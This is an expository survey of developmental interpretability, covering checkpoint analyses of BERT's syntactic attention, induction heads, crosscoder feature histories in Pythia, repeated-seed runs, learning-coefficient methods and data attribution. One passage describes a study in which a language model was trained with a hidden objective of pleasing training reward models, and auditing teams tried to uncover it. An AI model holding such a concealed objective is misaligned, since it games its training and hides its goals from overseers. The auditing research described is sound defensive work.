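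Saphra proposes repeating each analysis on several earlier checkpoints. She needed to do this herself after she and her colleagues found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. They could not tell from the final networks whether training got stuck in the worse cluster or whether slower runs had not left it yet. Checkpoints showed that networks near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued, though some other networks moved to the better cluster. Saphra doesn't think every claim needs earlier checkpoints. An investigator can establish from the final network alone that a neuron responds to a certain property.

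### Syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, tested the argument on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some attention heads in a trained BERT connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Earlier studies had found that removing these heads damaged the model more than removing others.

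Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they used the model's attention to predict which word each word depends on in 1,000 newspaper documents, and recorded the share of correct predictions. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other is not, so random guessing would score 50%.

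In three runs with different seeds, the loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to improve soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling. This order suggests that grammatical ability depends on the structure, but something else might have caused both changes. Another reason for doubt is that the strength of the structure did not correlate with grammatical ability among finished networks with different seeds.

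Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training by adding a term to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda\sum_i\ \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss, $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between two such words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one encourages it. The table below gives results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. They fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

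| Attention structure | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training increased the loss and reduced BLiMP accuracy by 7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. "Necessary" seems too strong a word for the effect on the average score, since the suppressed models still did much better than guessing. Encouraging the structure left BLiMP accuracy unchanged and made the loss much worse.

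The penalty also discourages attention between grammatically related words, whatever the model uses that attention for. A verb's object is often one of the best clues to the verb, so the suppressed models may have lost access to useful words rather than a grammatical mechanism. Penalising attention to equally informative words with no grammatical connection would help distinguish between these explanations.

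Briefly suppressing the structure slightly improved the loss, although the advantage disappeared with longer training. Chen and colleagues explain this by competition between strategies. When they suppressed the structure, the loss began to drop early, at about 6,000 steps, which suggests that the model was learning some other strategy. Lifting the penalty during this drop produced the worst models. When they lifted it much later, the usual jump in attention structure never occurred.

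An investigator with only the final weights of an ordinary BERT can test whether the model uses these attention heads now. The weights do not show whether BERT would have learned grammar without them, or whether relying on them early held back another strategy, because those questions are about what would happen in other training runs. Checkpoints from an ordinary run would not have answered them either, since they show only the order of events in that run.

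### How induction heads form

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies how 34 transformers develop the ability to copy a pattern from earlier in a text. The paper proposes a mechanism that uses two attention heads in different layers. One head copies information about each token into the next position. The other, the induction head, uses this information to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

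"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning, the model's ability to use earlier text, by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The gap was less than 0.15 nats until the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had grown to about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. Models with a single layer, which cannot form the two-step circuit that induction heads require, did not develop much in-context learning.

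Olsson and colleagues point out that this timing could also be explained by the models learning to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible at once. The largest models also had only 15 checkpoints, so a coincidence in time is weaker evidence in those models.

They then changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head compares what it is looking for with a vector at each position, called a key. The new version mixes each key with the previous one:

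$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

The number $\alpha$ is learned, and $\sigma$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. This change lets a single layer do what usually takes two. With it, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The change doesn't help layers combine in general, so the result favours induction heads over the alternative explanation, at least in small models.

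Olsson and colleagues got their most direct evidence by removing induction heads from small models without MLP blocks. Almost all in-context learning disappeared when they did this, from the start of the window to the end of training. They had no such experiments for their largest models. The steady score of 0.4 also does not prove that the mechanism stays the same. Predictions for the 50th token keep improving, so other mechanisms may be needed to maintain the gap.

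A component's role can change during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied small transformers whose induction heads were in the second layer. Early in training, the first layer's heads also reduced the loss through their direct connection to the output. At the end of training, cutting that connection lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. The connection is a leftover of the kind Saphra describes, but the first layer's heads may not be, since the induction heads depend on information from that layer.

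### Following features through pre-training

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked thousands of features through the training of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used 32 of the 154 published checkpoints. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each would produce 32 lists of features with no obvious way to match them, so they used a crosscoder, which reads all the checkpoints together:

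$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W_{\text{enc}}^{\theta}\,a^{\theta}(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}\,f(x) + c^{\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ runs over the checkpoints, $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation at checkpoint $\theta$, and $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. All the checkpoints share one list of latents, $f(x)$, but each has its own decoder. The crosscoder's training loss penalises long decoder vectors, so if a feature is absent at a checkpoint, its vector there shrinks towards zero. The vector's length across checkpoints therefore gives a history of the feature. Ge and colleagues checked this against linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a feature from the activations. The correlation between a vector's length and the probe's error averaged −0.87.

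Some features existed in the random initial weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and then lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Feature directions before and after this point were nearly perpendicular. Features that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in when features peaked.

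The crosscoder also showed how the model developed one grammatical ability, choosing "are" after "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark a phrase such as "near the desk" and its end. Different features contributed most at different times. An analysis of the final model alone would show only how the features ranked at the end of training.

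A model can keep changing internally after its performance stops improving. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), another study of Pythia checkpoints, reports that features that had detected particular tokens came to detect broader grammatical classes after accuracy had levelled off.

These histories are too coarse to show exactly when the change around step 1,000 happens, because Pythia has no published checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000. The timing also depends on how induction is defined. Ge and colleagues found that induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, when the model had been trained on roughly 20 to 200 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed before 5 billion tokens. The two studies used different models, and a feature in one layer that activates on ordinary text is not the same as a head that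 copies random tokens. Crosscoders may also find different features when trained from different seeds, as sparse autoencoders do.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) asked which concepts the loss is most sensitive to at each stage of training. They trained linear probes for 12 concepts, such as parts of speech, at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They then calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and measured what share of its squared length lies in the directions the probe uses. This calculation uses the same kind of gradient matrix as the neural feature ansatz.

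Suppose a probe uses 10 of 1,000 directions. A random choice of 10 would capture about 1% of the gradient, so a share of 4% is four times the expected amount and scores $\log_2 4 = 2$. Wang and colleagues subtract the score of a control probe, trained on randomly assigned labels, and call the result Concept Energy. It first peaked before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. For some concepts it peaked again later, so the loss can be sensitive to a concept during several separate periods even when the probe improves steadily.

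The comparison is somewhat biased towards this order, because it compares the earliest of possibly several peaks with the single steepest improvement. Wang and colleagues also note that nobody has independently validated the assumption that changes in a probe's performance reflect when a model acquires a concept.

### Stages in repeated runs

Patterns found in the checkpoints of a single training run may be specific to its random seed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 additional Pythia models, bringing the total to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches.

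The stages of training were very similar across runs. Performance and the linguistic information in the representations began to improve around step 1,000, and the linguistic information reached roughly its final level by step 10,000. Probe measurements changed in almost the same way during training in models of different sizes, with average correlations of at least 0.94.

The models' answers were less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because all the models began with the same wrong default answers, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. One run is therefore useful for predicting when things happen in another, but much less so for predicting the other model's answers.

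Two of the ten largest models had sudden spikes in the loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues sorted the checkpoints into five states using statistics of the weights, such as their overall size. Normal runs moved through the states in order, while the two outliers entered one of the states too early and later returned to previous ones. They deviated long before their performance suffered. However, reliably predicting final performance required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the method could not yet save much of the computation used by a failing run.

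The similarity between runs also limits what comparing them can show. If two changes happen around step 1,000 in every run, the comparison cannot show whether one depends on the other. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to intervene during training to link these stages to the formation of circuits. The learning rate may also explain part of the shared timing, since representations changed fastest around step 2,000, when its warm-up ended.

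*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-Training* found the same sequence of phases in OLMo, a separate model family from Pythia. The representations first collapsed into fewer dimensions and then expanded, at about the time the models memorised short word sequences most strongly. Ge and colleagues' measure of the space taken up by features also fell before it rose. The sequence is therefore unlikely to be specific to Pythia, although a learning-rate schedule shared by both families could contribute to it.

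### Measuring the loss landscape

These studies choose in advance what to track, such as attention heads or grammatical concepts. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) propose looking for phase transitions, which are sudden changes in a network's structure during training. They hope to explain the final network by understanding one transition at a time. They want to detect transitions using quantities from singular learning theory, especially the learning coefficient.

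The local learning coefficient is the same quantity, measured around one checkpoint. An investigator can estimate it by sampling weights near the checkpoint with probability proportional to $e^{-nL}$ and multiplying the average excess loss by $n$. If the loss is $p^2 + q^2$, the average excess is $1/n$, so the coefficient is 1. If the loss is $p^2$ and does not depend on $q$, the average is $1/(2n)$, so the coefficient is ½. Both values match those calculated earlier from volumes.

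*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked this quantity, along with internal structure and behaviour, as transformers trained in two settings. It describes its evidence of a connection between them as preliminary. Wang and colleagues describe later work that used a refined version of the quantity to find stages in individual parts of a model. The method needs no list of features, so it is useful when nobody knows what a network is learning. For the same reason, an investigator can use a change in the coefficient to choose which point in training to examine, but not to identify what has formed.

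The theory describes transitions in a Bayesian learner, not in gradient descent. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that most sudden changes in training are transitions in the theory's sense, because both depend on the shape of the loss. In a review of their proposal, Vanessa Kosoy calls the relation between Bayesian learning and gradient descent one of the theory's missing pieces.

Hoogland and colleagues note that their programme could fail if most structures form gradually, or if transitions are too frequent, large or unconnected to simplify anything. Ge and colleagues found that some features appeared abruptly and others slowly, so an account based only on transitions would probably be incomplete.

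### What the training data can explain

Training data can help choose between explanations that fit the same network. Saphra discusses the claim that language models represent sentences as grammatical trees. The evidence for it is that words close together in the tree have similar representations. But such words also tend to occur together, as in "football match", and the similarity might come from that alone. Counting how often pairs of words occur together in the training data shows how much of the similarity could be explained this way.

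To explain why the loss falls so quickly before most features have formed, Ge and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in a sample of 10 million tokens from SlimPajama. Early in training, the predictions came close to these frequencies, and the loss approached the lowest value possible when predicting from these frequencies alone, so the model was apparently learning little else. The comparison is approximate because Pythia was trained on a different dataset, the Pile.

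Samuel Marks and colleagues tested a more practical use in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model with a hidden objective: to do whatever it believed the reward models used in training would rate highly. Four teams then tried to discover what was unusual about it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed.

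This result shows that extensive access can make an audit succeed, but it doesn't show how much the data contributed. The fourth team lacked both the data and the weights, and a single team may also fail through lack of skill or bad luck. Isolating the value of the data would require several teams with only the weights and several with both. Marks and colleagues had also planted the objective, partly by training the model on descriptions of the reward models' errors. A search of the data could find those descriptions. If a model developed an objective by accident, its training data might contain nothing so explicit.

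### Tracing an output to training examples

Researchers use data attribution to estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. One definition of that contribution is the difference between the network's output and its output when retrained without the example. Suppose the one-weight network has two training examples: input 2 should give 6, and input 1 should give 4. The squared error is lowest at a weight of 3.2. Without the second example, it is lowest at 3. For an input of 5, the network outputs 16 with the second example and 15 without it, so that example's contribution is 1.

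Retraining a large language model once for every training example is infeasible, so attribution methods approximate each example's effect. One approach uses the neural tangent kernel to estimate how much a small training step on one example changes the model's output for another input. An investigator with the training data and checkpoints can calculate this change at each checkpoint and add up the changes.

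The sum differs from the effect of removing the example. In the small network, the two examples' effects cancel when the weight is 3.2. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.05, the second example moves the answer by +0.4 in each step on both examples and the first moves it by −0.4, so the network no longer changes. After another 100 steps, the second example's total has grown by 40, although removing it would still change the answer by 1. An attribution score is therefore hard to interpret unless its definition matches the question.

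In large networks, noise also makes the effect of a single training example hard to measure. Kwok and colleagues found that changing one initial weight can make training produce a different network, and removing an example may do the same. Comparing one run with the example and one without it would then mix the example's own effect with the effect of this divergence. Suppose the example changes the probability of an answer by 0.001, and this probability varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. An investigator would need 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it to reduce the standard error of the comparison to half the effect. Examples with larger effects, or groups of similar examples, would be much easier to detect.

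An attribution could still be a useful lead. If the highest-scoring examples for a strange answer all come from one website, the investigator can retrain a small model without that website's pages to see whether the answer changes.

### The cost of history and the need for intervention

Saphra says that repeating an analysis on checkpoints involves very little overhead, which is true if the checkpoints exist and the analysis takes little compute. Access to checkpoints is a greater obstacle than storage. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 6.9 billion weights takes up 13.8 gigabytes, so 154 checkpoints take up about 2.1 terabytes. But Saphra points out that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, even when they give researchers some access to a model's internals, and that researchers can hardly ever examine more than one training run of a large model.

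Some analyses also require a lot of compute. The compute needed to train a crosscoder grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at models with 410 million weights because they could not afford repeated runs of larger ones. Chen and colleagues had to train each version of BERT three times, and an outside investigator studying a commercial model could not run such experiments.

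Even a complete training history would leave some questions about the final network open, because a mechanism that formed at step 1,000 may have no role at step 143,000, as with the direct connection from the first layer's attention heads. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the developmental interpretability proposal, suspects that the information needed to understand a structure is present at the transition itself. If he is right, investigators may be able to explain how a structure arose by studying a few well-chosen checkpoints instead of following its formation step by step. To find out whether a deployed model still relies on the structure, investigators still have to change the structure in that model and measure the effect.
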